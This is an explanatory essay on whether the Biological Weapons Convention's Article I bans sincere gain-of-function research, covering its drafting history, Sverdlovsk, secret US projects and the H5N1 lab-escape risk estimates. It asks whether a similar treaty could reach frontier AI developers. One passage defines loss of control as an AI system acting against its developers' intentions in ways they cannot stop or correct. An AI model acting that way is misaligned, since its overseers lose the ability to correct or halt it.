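# Does the Biological Weapons Convention Cover Dangerous Research Done for Peaceful Purposes? Gain-of-Function Work and the Lesson for AI

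## The treaty and the experiments in question

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is the international treaty by which countries give up biological weapons, which are bacteria, viruses and other living agents, or toxins produced by organisms, intended to harm people, animals or plants. Countries began signing it on 10 April 1972, and it took effect on 26 March 1975. *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), calls it the first multilateral disarmament treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. The treaty has only fifteen articles and no end date.

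An earlier agreement, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, was narrower. Adopted after the gas attacks of the First World War, it outlawed the use of poison gas and bacteriological methods in war but left countries free to develop and store such weapons, which several did. *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention* (Lele, 2025) recounts that German agents had already tried in 1915 to infect livestock bound for the Allies with anthrax. European countries worked on biological weapons through the 1930s and 1940s despite the Protocol, and Japan used them against China.

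Diplomats then disagreed for years over whether to deal with biological and chemical weapons together. The U.S. Department of State's history of the treaty, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological…*, describes how they resolved the question. Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone in July 1969, and the Soviet Union objected. The United States backed Britain, partly because many armies kept chemical weapons as a deterrent and would not give them up without reliable assurance about everyone else's. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced all biological warfare and confined the American programme to defensive research such as immunization. The Soviet Union accepted a separate treaty in March 1971, and by August the two powers had submitted identical drafts. The American renunciation ended a weapons programme but allowed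 research on dangerous germs to continue, and the treaty that followed makes much the same distinction.

The BWC now binds 189 countries, known as its states parties. UNODA's *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) gives that figure and lists the eight countries that have not joined. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria signed the treaty but never ratified it, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel did neither. Some sources, including *Biological weapons and health security threats* from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), give a count of 190. That appears to be a mistake, because a background paper by the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025) lists Comoros as the 188th member in February 2025, and only Kiribati has joined since.

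### A ban without inspectors

No permanent body checks whether these countries comply with the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an international organisation to carry it out, while the BWC has the Support Unit, which member countries enlarged from three staff to four in 2022. The unit helps to run meetings and collects the annual reports in which governments describe their high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks. Countries agreed to exchange these reports in 1986, but many still do not send one. As of September 2025, the most reports submitted in a single year was 113.

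A government that suspects another of cheating can raise the matter with it directly or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. These options offer little protection against violations. The Soviet Union, which had helped write the treaty, ran a very large secret biological weapons programme for years after ratifying it.

The difficulty is partly technical. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) points out that any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry could make biological weapons. An inspector can count a factory's fermentation tanks, but they look the same whether the owner wants a vaccine or a weapon.

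During the 1990s, negotiators worked on a binding protocol to strengthen the treaty, but the talks stopped in 2001. Verification returned to the agenda only in 2022, when the treaty's Review Conference (the meeting, usually every five years, at which states parties record shared understandings of the treaty) set up a working group. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports from Geneva, records that after the August 2026 session delegates had agreed at least informally on 93.5 per cent of the draft report's text. But the group decides by consensus, no paragraph is final until the whole report is, and only one session remains, on 7–11 December, before the next Review Conference in 2027.

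Success there would not by itself settle how the treaty applies to risky experiments. The draft's passage on what future verification talks might cover uses language from the treaty's central prohibitions, in Article I. Any future inspectors would presumably look for breaches of that article, and someone would still have to decide whether a dangerous experiment with a peaceful aim breaches it.

### The words that matter

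Under Article I, each country promises never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities" with "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The article also bans weapons and delivery equipment designed for hostile use.

"Prophylactic" means preventing disease, as vaccines do. "Protective" covers things such as masks and detectors. A laboratory may keep and grow even a deadly germ if it has a peaceful reason for having that germ in that amount. The International Committee of the Red Cross says in its overview, *The Biological Weapons Convention*, that the ban on agents "is not absolute". Lawyers call the rule the general purpose criterion, because whether an agent is legal depends on the justification for having it rather than on a list of forbidden germs.

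The promise binds governments, and Article IV extends it to universities and companies by obliging each country to prohibit and prevent the same activities on its own territory. But the treaty's drafters also wanted more peaceful work on pathogens, so in Article X countries undertake to share equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful biology as fully as they can.

### Gain-of-function research

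Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property. In that broad sense, it is a routine part of biology. The bacteria that make human insulin have gained a function, and so has a flu strain that vaccine makers have adapted to grow well in production. Researchers also study how bacteria become resistant to a new antibiotic, to learn how long the drug will keep working.

The dispute is about a much smaller set of experiments, which make a pathogen more transmissible, more harmful or harder to counter with drugs and vaccines. Most of these could not lead to a pandemic either. To cause one, a pathogen has to spread easily from person to person, make a good share of the people it infects seriously ill, and meet a population with little immunity to it. Rabies kills almost everyone who develops symptoms, but people hardly ever catch it from one another. Common cold viruses spread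 widely but kill few people. People worry about experiments that take a pathogen with most of the dangerous properties and add the missing one.

H5N1 bird flu is the standard case. It has killed about half of the people with confirmed infections but does not spread readily among humans. According to NTI, two research groups had results in 2011 showing that it could spread between mammals.

Scientists who do these experiments justify them on public health grounds. Surveillance teams constantly find animal viruses and cannot tell which ones are cause for concern. If an experiment identifies the traits that help a virus adapt to people, the teams know what to watch for. Vaccine and drug developers want to test their products against a threat before it arrives. Some researchers also argue that these experiments are the only direct way to answer certain questions, such as whether a particular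 bird virus could ever spread among mammals.

Critics reply that safer methods can answer most of these questions and that the results have done little to change what health agencies do. This disagreement matters a great deal for policy, but it is about whether the work is worth doing, and both sides can accept that the researchers are trying to prevent disease.

### Accident and misuse

Two different things can go wrong with a dangerous pathogen in a laboratory, and the precautions against them have different names.

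Biosafety is the use of containment and safe practices, such as sealed cabinets, filtered air, protective clothing and training, to prevent accidental exposure or release. When it fails, nobody intended the harm. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school, caught smallpox and died. She worked one floor above a laboratory that was studying the virus. Investigators concluded that her infection came from that laboratory, though how the virus reached her is still disputed.

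Biosecurity means preventing the theft, misuse or deliberate release of dangerous biological material or information. In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines at an Army biodefence laboratory. He died before any trial. If the FBI was right, the spores came from a programme with a sound peaceful justification and became a weapon because one scientist intended harm.

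Preventing accidents and preventing misuse overlap in practice, since a locked door helps with both. Experiments that strengthen a pathogen also carry both risks, because the organism might escape and the published results might help someone repeat the work to cause harm. But the distinction matters for reading the BWC, which is a treaty about weapons. Its text mentions safety precautions only once, in Article II, where they apply to destroying or converting existing stocks.

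### Two ways to write a ban

Any lawmaker regulating a dangerous activity must choose between a purpose test and a hazard test. A purpose test permits or bans the activity according to what it is for. The law treats crowbars this way, so a builder may carry one to work, but a burglar may not carry the same one to a break-in. A hazard test permits or bans the activity according to the harm it could cause, whatever its purpose. Speed limits work this way, so a driver who speeds because he is late for a funeral breaks the law, as does one who is racing.

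For much of biology the choice makes no difference, because the two tests agree. The interesting cases are the ones where they come apart.

| Activity | Under a pure purpose test | Under a pure hazard test |
|---|---|---|
| Growing a weakened, harmless strain for a vaccine | Lawful | Lawful |
| Filling warheads with anthrax | Banned | Banned |
| A weapons project whose agent turns out to be harmless | Banned | Lawful |
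| Creating a pathogen able to start a pandemic, in order to prepare a vaccine | Lawful | Banned |

Each test also requires information that regulators may not have. To apply a purpose test, they must find out what people intend, and people can lie. A hazard test requires them to estimate how dangerous an experiment is before anyone has done it, even though the experiment may be meant to find that out.

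Actual laws often combine different tests. Article I looks like a purpose test, but it also refers to "types" and "quantities" of agents, and some lawyers and scientists have argued that certain agents are so dangerous that no peaceful purpose could justify making them. On that view, the purpose test includes a hazard test, and the result in the last row of the table would be different.

### The question

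The first of three questions is whether Article I of the BWC bans an experiment that could create a pathogen able to start a pandemic when the researchers sincerely aim to study or prevent disease. The answer has to hold for honest researchers, because a weapons programme disguised as medical research breaches the convention on any reading.

The second part is whether any other rule bans such work if Article I does not. That rule could be another international agreement, a national law, or a condition attached to research money, such as the United States policy of 20 July 2026 that bars federal funding for what it defines as dangerous gain-of-function research. These rules differ in which laboratories they bind. A funding condition in one country does not bind privately funded laboratories there or laboratories abroad, but a pathogen that escaped from either could cross borders within days.

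The third part concerns whether a BWC-style treaty banning AI systems with no peaceful justification would apply at all to companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Companies build these models for research, business and everyday use, but some of the people who build them warn that they could do catastrophic harm that nobody intended. One example is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' or operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it.

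## How Article I separates weapons from peaceful work

The first paragraph of Article I covers germs and toxins and makes an exception for peaceful purposes. The second covers "weapons, equipment or means of delivery" designed to use those agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict, and it has no such exception. Questions about laboratory research nearly always fall under the first paragraph, because studying a virus does not usually involve a weapon to deliver it.

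### The banned acts and the agents

The verbs in Article I, from "develop" to "retain", cover more than production. A government breaks the treaty if it buys anthrax for a weapon, even if it has never made any, or if it keeps a weapons stock that it made before joining.

Article I does not list use among the acts it bans. According to CBW Events' *BWC Negotiations Chronology*, the British ambassador, Henry Hainworth, argued in August 1971 that a treaty against preparing biological weapons was an obvious place to repeat the promise not to use them. Several other delegations thought that the Geneva Protocol already dealt with use and that repeating the promise might weaken it. The omission matters less than it seems to because, as the ICRC overview points out, nobody can use a weapon without first possessing it, and Article I bans possession. In 1996 the Review Conference also stated that any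 use would breach Article I.

The treaty does not define a biological agent. In 1970 the World Health Organization had described biological agents as those that do harm by multiplying inside a person, animal or plant. Toxins cannot multiply, but Article I covers them "whatever their origin or method of production", so a toxin is covered whether someone extracts it from bacteria or synthesises it from chemicals. The negotiators' own account, the United Nations' *Report of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament* (1971), credits Sweden with suggesting this broad treatment of toxins.

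Some borderline cases remain disputed. Bijl, Cürük and Ding, in *The INTENT Framework*, recall that in 1996 Cuba accused the United States of dropping a crop-eating insect on its farms from an aircraft. In the meetings that followed, Denmark and the Netherlands held that the treaty does not cover insects. An altered virus does not raise this problem, because Review Conferences have confirmed that Article I applies to agents that people have modified or created as well as to natural ones. Whether a gain-of-function experiment is legal therefore depends on its justification.

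### Types and quantities

Suppose a company makes an anthrax vaccine for cattle. It starts each batch from a seed stock, a few frozen vials of the bacterium. The company needs this type of organism to make its product, and a few vials are a sensible number to keep. Article I allows the seed stock, even though a thief could grow a dangerous amount from a single vial.

Now suppose the company also stores several tonnes of the same bacterium, many times more than it could ever turn into vaccine. Vaccine production still justifies holding that type of bacterium, but not that quantity. Unless the company can explain the excess, the stockpile breaches Article I, even if nobody has built a weapon to go with it.

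It makes more sense to read "of types and in quantities" as making an agent illegal if either its type or its quantity lacks a justification. If both had to lack one, the warehouse would be legal, because cattle vaccine justifies the type, and the mention of quantities would have no effect. A team that keeps a strain because no known drug can treat it, and that has no plan to study drugs, diagnosis or anything else peaceful, has no justification for even one vial.

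The treaty sets no numerical limit on how much of an agent a country may hold. According to the ICRC overview, countries have never agreed how much each purpose requires, and the treaty does not oblige them to declare what they hold. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, limits each country to one tonne in total of the most dangerous chemicals on its lists, and only for permitted purposes. A similar limit would be much less effective for biological agents. Unlike nerve gas, bacteria reproduce, so a country could stay under any limit until the month it decided to build a weapon. Some peaceful work also requires large stocks. A country that vaccinates all its cattle needs far more material than a research laboratory does.

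### The three permitted purposes

The word "prophylactic" has a broader meaning in the treaty than in ordinary speech. During the negotiations, delegates explained that it includes diagnosis and treatment as well as immunization.

"Protective" was added late, at the suggestion of the Netherlands and Italy. The text that the United States and the Soviet Union presented in August 1971 had mentioned only "prophylactic or other peaceful purposes". A government might have used the new word to justify a stockpile of germ weapons, by arguing that the weapons protected its people by deterring attackers. Both superpowers stated that the word gave no basis for getting around the treaty. According to the United Nations report, they said it made clear that countries could develop devices and methods for protecting people against biological agents. An army may therefore grow a germ to test whether a mask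 keeps it out, but it may not keep germs for deterrence or retaliation.

The phrase "other peaceful purposes" is the vaguest of the three. The ICRC overview says its meaning has stayed unclear and assumes it includes scientific experiments. It must also include a good deal of ordinary commerce. Clinics all over the world inject tiny amounts of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, to smooth wrinkles, and nobody thinks this breaches the BWC.

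A scientist who alters a flu virus to help prepare a vaccine can rely on the prophylactic purpose, and one who only wants to understand how flu spreads can rely on "other peaceful purposes". The scientist's employer does not matter, since military and university laboratories can each have lawful or unlawful purposes.

### A sincere aim or a good reason

"Justification" could mean the holder's sincere purpose or a reason that other people can examine and accept. The two usually lead to the same conclusion, but they can differ when someone is honest and mistaken. Suppose the director of the vaccine company miscalculates and orders several tonnes of anthrax, truly believing that the cattle need it. The stockpile is legal if sincerity is enough, but illegal if the reason has to stand up to examination.

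The English text favours the second meaning, because Article I requires a justification for the types and quantities of agents, and an intention alone is not a justification. The drafting history also supports this reading. In March 1971 the Soviet Union and its allies submitted a text that an American government archive titles *Communist Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling* (1971). It would have banned agents "not designed for" preventing disease or for other peaceful purposes, which seems to refer to the maker's intention. The final English version instead uses "justification", a word Britain had used in its own draft.

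However, English is only one of the treaty's five equally authoritative languages. The French version bans agents that "ne sont pas destinés à" (are not intended for) peaceful purposes, and the Russian is close to the French. When official versions of a treaty differ, international law calls for the meaning that best reconciles them in light of the treaty's aim. One meaning that fits all of them is that the holder's purpose must really be peaceful and could plausibly require that agent in that amount. The mistaken director would fail this test because nobody vaccinating cattle could need that much.

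Bijl and colleagues read the definition as depending on intent, which they think is practically impossible to prove. They suggest that assessors look instead at things they can observe, such as whether a laboratory has a reason to hold high-risk agents, has senior staff supervising the work, has safety plans, and lets outsiders examine what it does. Assessors would then place each laboratory in one of four tiers, and those in the worst tier could face an international investigation.

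This would give inspectors evidence to assess, but some of it is weak. A hospital laboratory with no interest in weapons may lack a safety plan out of carelessness, while a competent weapons programme would have reason to maintain excellent containment, if only to protect its staff. Bijl and colleagues accept that their approach could blur the line between accidental failures and deliberate violations. Their worst tier includes "dangerous negligence", although Article I does not mention negligence.

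An outsider assessing a dangerous experiment could ask whether its stated purpose is genuine and whether the agent fits that purpose. That would expose liars and catch the director with the warehouse. Alternatively, the outsider could ask whether the purpose is important enough to justify the danger to everyone else. A sincere and competent scientist could pass the first test but fail the second.

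Article I clearly calls for the first of these examinations. The second is much harder to find in its text, which mentions neither the probability of an accident nor the number of people it might kill. Those who hold that no peaceful purpose could justify the most dangerous agents need something like this second examination to support their conclusion.

The treaty also gives nobody the job of assessing whether work is justified. The minister George Thomson told Parliament in 1969 that Britain had left inspections out of its first draft because they would have to be so intrusive that many states would find them politically unacceptable (Hansard, *Geneva Disarmament Committee Draft Treaty*). France refused to sign the finished treaty because it lacked inspections. Its representative told the United Nations in November 1971 that a state could not rely on the goodwill of others alone where its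 security was at stake, and France did not join until 1984. In practice, each government first decides whether its own work is justified, and other governments can object if they find out about it.

### How research dropped out of the text

Article I does not list "research" among the banned acts, though an early draft did. Britain's proposal of 10 July 1969, which appears in full in CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019), would have obliged countries not to "conduct, assist or permit research aimed at production" of the banned agents.

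The Soviet-bloc draft of March 1971 did not contain the research clause, but it did say that countries must not "develop" banned agents, a verb the British draft had not used. The American and Soviet text of August 1971 kept "develop", added "retain" and also left out research, as did the final version, which twelve countries submitted on 28 September. Joseph Godber, a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament in November that the finished text covered much the same ground as the British draft but came directly from the Soviet one, according to Hansard (1971).

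Walker's *The UK and Why 'Research' Was Dropped from the Draft* (2012) examines why Britain gave up the research clause it had proposed. The negotiators' report to the United Nations credits particular countries with many changes of wording but does not mention this one. The ICRC overview offers a possible reason, which is that civilian research is hard to distinguish from military research, and defensive military research from offensive. If nobody could apply the ban, it might only have led to accusations.

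The absence of the word "research" from Article I has a limited effect. A scientist who creates a new strain has done research, but he has also developed and produced an agent, and if he keeps it in the freezer, he has retained it. Article I lists all three acts, so if his purpose is to build a weapon, calling the work research does not exempt him. The omission matters more before anyone has an agent. A government that pays people to read the scientific literature and work out which disease would make the best weapon would have broken the British clause. Under the final text, someone would have to show that this reading already amounted to developing the agent, and the boundary between research and development in biology is not at all clear.

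The British clause, the strictest wording proposed in 1969, also depended on purpose. It covered research "aimed at" making agents that had no peaceful justification. A team that made a flu virus more transmissible in order to prepare a vaccine would have had a different aim, so the clause probably would not have covered its work.

Another change, the removal of the word "independent", may have mattered more. Britain's 1969 draft required an "independent peaceful justification", but the word had gone by August 1971. The test is a little looser without it, because it might have stopped a weapons programme from defending an agent by pointing to some minor medical use.

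### Clues elsewhere in the treaty

Lawyers interpreting a disputed phrase also look at the rest of the document. The BWC's preamble, which sets out why the countries made the agreement, states their determination "to exclude completely the possibility" of biological agents and toxins being used as weapons. Preventing accidents is not part of that aim. "Completely" is a strong word, and it could be read to rule out experiments that create a deadlier virus, since a thief or a later government could use the virus as a weapon. But keeping any dangerous germ creates the same possibility, and Article I plainly permits that when there is a peaceful reason for it.

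Article II, the only one that mentions safety precautions, gives stronger evidence. Countries had nine months after the treaty took effect to destroy their biological weapons or divert them to peaceful purposes, and the precautions apply to that work. The Soviet-bloc draft already had a short version of this duty. By August 1971 the text required the precautions to protect the population and the environment, and the final version says "populations". According to the ICRC overview, the plural means that a country must protect its neighbours as well as its own people.

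The negotiators did think about germs escaping by accident. They wrote a safety rule for disposing of old weapons, but not for laboratories doing peaceful work. A lawyer would normally infer from the text, soundly, that the treaty imposes no such rule on laboratories, although countries have since discussed biosafety in connection with their duty under Article IV to pass national laws. But the omission does not show that anyone in 1971 considered dangerous peaceful experiments and decided to exempt them. Scientists had not yet begun to splice genes from one organism into another, and the delegates had large existing stocks of weapons to worry about. The United States had started destroying its own that July.

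Article X protects peaceful biology directly. Besides the promise to share, it requires countries to carry out the treaty without hampering one another's economic or technological development. *BWC Article X* (2025), a study based on interviews with treaty delegations and other experts, traces this language to the Soviet-bloc draft of 1971, which largely copied it from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries outside both Cold War blocs then asked for an additional duty to cooperate in developing and applying new biological discoveries, and the final text includes one. This duty gave countries that had never wanted biological weapons a reason to join.

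Governments have argued about Article X ever since. Cuba, Iran and Venezuela, among others, say that American sanctions and export controls violate it by keeping medical and laboratory supplies from them. The countries they accuse answer that they give plenty of help and do not block legitimate trade. Since no one has defined what the article requires, each government applies its own interpretation.

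Article X makes a broad reading of Article I harder to defend. If "no justification" covered a wide range of medical research that might go wrong, countries would have promised in one article to help each other do work that they had banned in another. But Article X does not settle the matter, because it protects only activities with peaceful purposes and so depends on the same distinction as Article I. It also does not prevent countries from having safety rules, since a government can require high-containment laboratories and still say that it is not hampering anyone's development.

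### The secret American projects

On 4 September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed three secret American projects that were borderline cases of "protective" work. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had copied a small Soviet germ bomb and tested it without any live agent. The Pentagon had built a small germ factory from equipment on open sale, to see whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed, and had grown only harmless organisms in it. Pentagon officials also planned to recreate a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had altered, to find out whether the American vaccine still worked against it.

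The government said all three were defensive and legal. Critics replied that the United States would never accept this explanation from Iran or Russia. The newspaper reported that some American officials had doubted whether the treaty allowed the bomb.

The factory is the easiest of the three to defend, since the organisms were harmless and the aim was to learn how to spot a real weapons factory. The anthrax plan also has a good case, because making a small amount of a dangerous strain to test a vaccine looks like a prophylactic purpose, and both the agent and the quantity fit that purpose. This project also most resembles gain-of-function research, because it meant making something dangerous to prepare for it.

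The bomb is harder to justify because it falls under the second paragraph of Article I, which does not contain the word "protective". An earlier American argument also counts against it. When Switzerland joined the treaty, it claimed the right to decide for itself which items counted as banned weapons or equipment, and the United States objected. According to the ICRC overview, the United States held that the treaty covers items whose design shows that they could have no use other than the banned one, as well as items that someone intended to be capable of the banned use. A bomb for scattering germs seems to fit that description.

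The critics have the better argument about the bomb, though reasonable lawyers could disagree. The government's defenders can point out that the second paragraph refers to "hostile purposes" and that the CIA had none, because it wanted to know how the Soviet weapon would perform. This is a fair reading of the words, but it would allow any country to build and test germ bombs as long as it said it was studying the threat.

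Keeping the projects secret did separate damage. The United States had left them out of its annual reports to the other members. If officials are right that a project is protective, the treaty permits it even if no one else knows about it. But other governments cannot examine a justification they have never heard, and when they learn of the project, they have reason to wonder what else they have not been told. American officials also told the *New York Times* that the wish to keep such projects secret was one reason the Bush administration had rejected the verification protocol that summer.

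The next Review Conference began eleven weeks after the story appeared. Rissanen (2002) reports in *Left in Limbo* that it opened with accusations of biological weapons development and that delegates suspended it in a dispute over the future of the group that had been negotiating the protocol.

The same argument continues with the roles reversed. Portside's *50-Year-Old Bioweapons Treaty Is Dangerously Flawed, Researchers Say*, a reprint of a 2025 article from the journal *Science*, reports that satellite images show a new high-containment laboratory at Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow, where Soviet scientists once turned smallpox and Ebola into weapons. Russia says it is modernising the site to develop defences against biological weapons. The U.S. State Department concluded in 2024 that Russia has an offensive programme. Such a laboratory would be useful for either purpose, so the images cannot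 show who is right.

### Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten infected meat. The United States raised its suspicions with Moscow in March 1980, during the treaty's first Review Conference, and received the same answer.

For more than a decade, nobody outside the country could disprove the story. In the early 1990s a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson went to the city and worked out where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military compound, and farm animals had died further along the same line. Bad meat would not have caused deaths in that pattern. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak.

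The Soviet Union violated Article I at Sverdlovsk by producing anthrax for weapons. The production was a violation whether or not any anthrax escaped. The Soviet Union had also told other countries that it possessed no banned agents or weapons, which the ICRC overview describes as untrue. The accident gave outsiders a reason to suspect the weapons work.

The anthrax cloud did not prove the purpose of the Soviet programme either. It showed that a laboratory had anthrax, but a laboratory working on vaccines or protective equipment might have some too. Outsiders learned the programme's purpose mainly from scientists who defected and from what Russian officials later admitted.

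If the same spores had escaped from a genuine vaccine factory, the same people would have died, but the Soviet Union would not have breached Article I. A similar accident happened in 2019, when a factory in Lanzhou, China, that made animal vaccines released the bacteria that cause brucellosis, a disease people usually catch from livestock. More than 10,000 people tested positive, over a hundred times the number of known cases at Sverdlovsk, although brucellosis is far less deadly than inhaled anthrax. The Chinese authorities punished the factory's managers and compensated residents. The release was an industrial safety matter rather than a case for the BWC.

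## The bird flu experiments and the risk of a laboratory accident

By 2011 two research groups had made H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between mammals. Unlike the bacteria that escaped at Lanzhou, these viruses did not exist in nature, as far as anyone knew. Ron Fouchier led one group, at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other, at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and the University of Tokyo. Both worked with ferrets, which develop many of the same flu symptoms as people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) helped pay for both projects, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*.

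### What the researchers wanted

The groups wanted to know whether H5N1 could start a human pandemic. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* explains that they also looked for genetic markers linked to spread among mammals, which surveillance teams could use as warning signs. Supporters valued the proof that such a virus was possible because it gave governments a reason to prepare.

Fouchier at first said he had made "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". When the groups tried to publish, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee that advises the US government, asked them to wait while it examined the security risks. Its members feared that the details would help someone build a weapon. The board recommended publication in March 2012 after seeing revised papers, and *Nature* and *Science* printed the two studies that May and June.

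Flu researchers had meanwhile announced a voluntary 60-day pause on this kind of work, but it lasted a year. Simon Wain-Hobson, an HIV researcher at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, complained that the flu researchers had also decided for themselves when to end it. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, he thought the decision had left out governments, funders and international organisations.

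The argument over publication was mainly about biosecurity, but withholding a paper does not reduce the risk that the virus will escape from the laboratory. In February 2012 *A Plea for Caution* argued that keeping the new viruses offered limited benefit and could do enormous harm, and that only a few laboratories with the highest level of containment should work with them. The US government addressed the risk of accidents in October 2014, when it paused new funding for experiments expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Scientists on both sides then tried to quantify the risk.

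### From one infection to a death toll

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and offered a sample calculation. It multiplies the chance that a laboratory worker catches the virus by the chance that the infection spreads out of control and by the number of people a pandemic would kill.

The first number comes from American laboratories registered to handle especially dangerous germs and toxins. From 2004 to 2010 they operated for a total of 2,044 laboratory-years, where a laboratory-year is one laboratory operating for one year. In that time, four workers caught infections in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels of containment. That is a rate of about 0.2 per cent per laboratory-year, or one infection every 500 laboratory-years.

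Lipsitch and Inglesby took the second number from mathematical models of outbreaks, in which the chance that one infected worker would set off global spread ranged from 5 to 60 per cent. At the low end, 5 per cent of 0.2 per cent is 0.01 per cent, which would mean one pandemic per 10,000 laboratory-years.

Flu pandemics have historically infected between 24 and 38 per cent of the world's population. For a population of about 7 billion, as it was at the time of the experiments, the lower figure gives roughly 1.7 billion infections. If the virus had become much milder and killed only 1 per cent of those infected, about 17 million people would die. A 0.01 per cent chance of 17 million deaths is an expected toll of about 1,700 for each year that one laboratory does the work. This is an average over many years with no deaths and a very rare year with millions.

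With the highest inputs, the infection has a 60 per cent chance of spreading, the pandemic reaches 38 per cent of humanity, and it kills 60 per cent of those infected, close to the death rate then recorded in confirmed human cases of H5N1. Such a pandemic kills about 1.6 billion people, and the expected toll is 1.9 million deaths per laboratory-year. Lipsitch and Inglesby published different totals of 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year, and 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths in a pandemic. The 2 million looks like a slip, because their inputs give 17 million, and only 17 million leads to their figure of 2,000.

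They presented the result as an illustration and listed reasons it might be too high. For example, flu laboratories often use stricter containment than the laboratories in the data, and a virus that spreads between ferrets might not spread between people. The result might also be too low, because the infections they counted came only from level 3 laboratories, while the laboratory-years included other levels.

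### Fouchier's answer

Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, objected that historical averages did not reflect the precautions at his laboratory. His staff handle the virus in airtight cabinets with built-in gloves and work in pairs when they handle animals. Their H5N1 vaccinations are up to date, and they have antiviral drugs ready in case of an accident.

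He began with the same American records but counted infections per worker. None of the reported infections involved a virus, so he put the risk of catching one at less than 1 in 70,000 per worker per year. He assumed that his laboratory's equipment and training cut this risk at least tenfold. He then reduced it by 65 per cent for the vaccine and by another 80 per cent for the drugs. For the ten people allowed into the facility, he calculated less than one infection every million years.

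Fouchier next revised the chance that an infected worker would pass the virus on. He divided the range of 5 to 60 per cent by 100 because a vaccinated and treated person would shed less virus, by another 100 because the laboratory would quarantine anyone exposed, and by two because the virus had adapted to ferrets. He concluded that an infection from his laboratory would spread to others less than once in 33 billion years, and pointed out that the Earth is only about 5 billion years old.

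| Step in the calculation | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infection per laboratory-year | 1 in 500 | Less than 1 in 1 million |
| Chance that the infection spreads | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% |
| Chance of both per laboratory-year | 0.01% to 0.12% | Less than 1 in 33 billion |
| Deaths in a resulting pandemic | 17 million to 1.6 billion | No figure, but far fewer |
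| Expected deaths per laboratory-year | 1,700 to 1.9 million | Less than 0.05, even with 1.6 billion deaths in a pandemic |

The two sides differ about 2,000-fold on the chance of an infection and 20,000-fold on the chance that it spreads, so they disagree 40-million-fold about how likely an escape is. The lethality of the virus matters much less to the disagreement. Even with the worst death toll in the other calculation, Fouchier's probabilities would give about one expected death every 20 years.

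Most of the gap on spread comes from the two factors of 100, and both depend heavily on someone noticing the accident. A laboratory cannot quarantine a worker who does not know she has the virus. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, quarantine cannot reduce the overall risk more than tenfold, however well it works in the other nine.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, pointed out that investigators often cannot find the cause of a laboratory infection, which suggests that nobody noticed the exposure. For a worker who did get prompt treatment, they thought the vaccine and drugs would reduce infectiousness by a factor of five to eight. They called Fouchier's tenfold credit for better containment arbitrary and made a similar complaint about his factor for quarantine. They also argued that he had counted some protection twice,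 because many workers in the historical data also had vaccines and treatment.

Zero viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years also do not show that the risk is tiny. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as three divided by 2,044, or about 0.15 per cent, which is only slightly below the 0.2 per cent that Fouchier wanted to replace.

Lipsitch and Inglesby made the stronger argument, although their own estimate is probably too high for a laboratory as careful as Fouchier's. He was right to take airtight cabinets into account. But multiplying the safeguards' probabilities of failure is valid only if they fail independently, and a mislabelled tube carried to another building bypasses all of them at once. The figure of 33 billion years could be correct only if such mistakes were almost unimaginably rare.

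### The official assessment

The NIH hired the company Gryphon Scientific to conduct an independent study. The board advised on the study's design, and the NIH separately commissioned an ethical analysis, according to the board's draft report (NSABB, 2016). Over eight months, Gryphon compared work on modified flu viruses and coronaviruses with work on the natural strains to find out how much the modifications changed the risk, as described in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016).

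This comparison avoids part of the earlier dispute. Researchers can judge which of two viruses would do more damage after an accident in the same kind of laboratory without knowing exactly how often workers there make mistakes. However, the comparison does not show how large the overall risk is. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, explained that a relative measure was used because too much basic data about laboratory accidents was missing. They thought researchers could collect most of it with funding.

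Others have still drawn absolute figures from the study. The 2017 paper *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* uses it to put the yearly chance that an accident with such research in the United States would start a pandemic at between 0.002 and 0.1 per cent. It also cites Gryphon's estimate that a laboratory outbreak of natural flu strains could kill between 4 and 80 million people. Multiplying those ranges gives 80 to 80,000 expected deaths a year from all such research in the country. This estimate is rough, since an enhanced virus could be deadlier than a natural one, but even its low end is far above any figure that Fouchier's probabilities would give.

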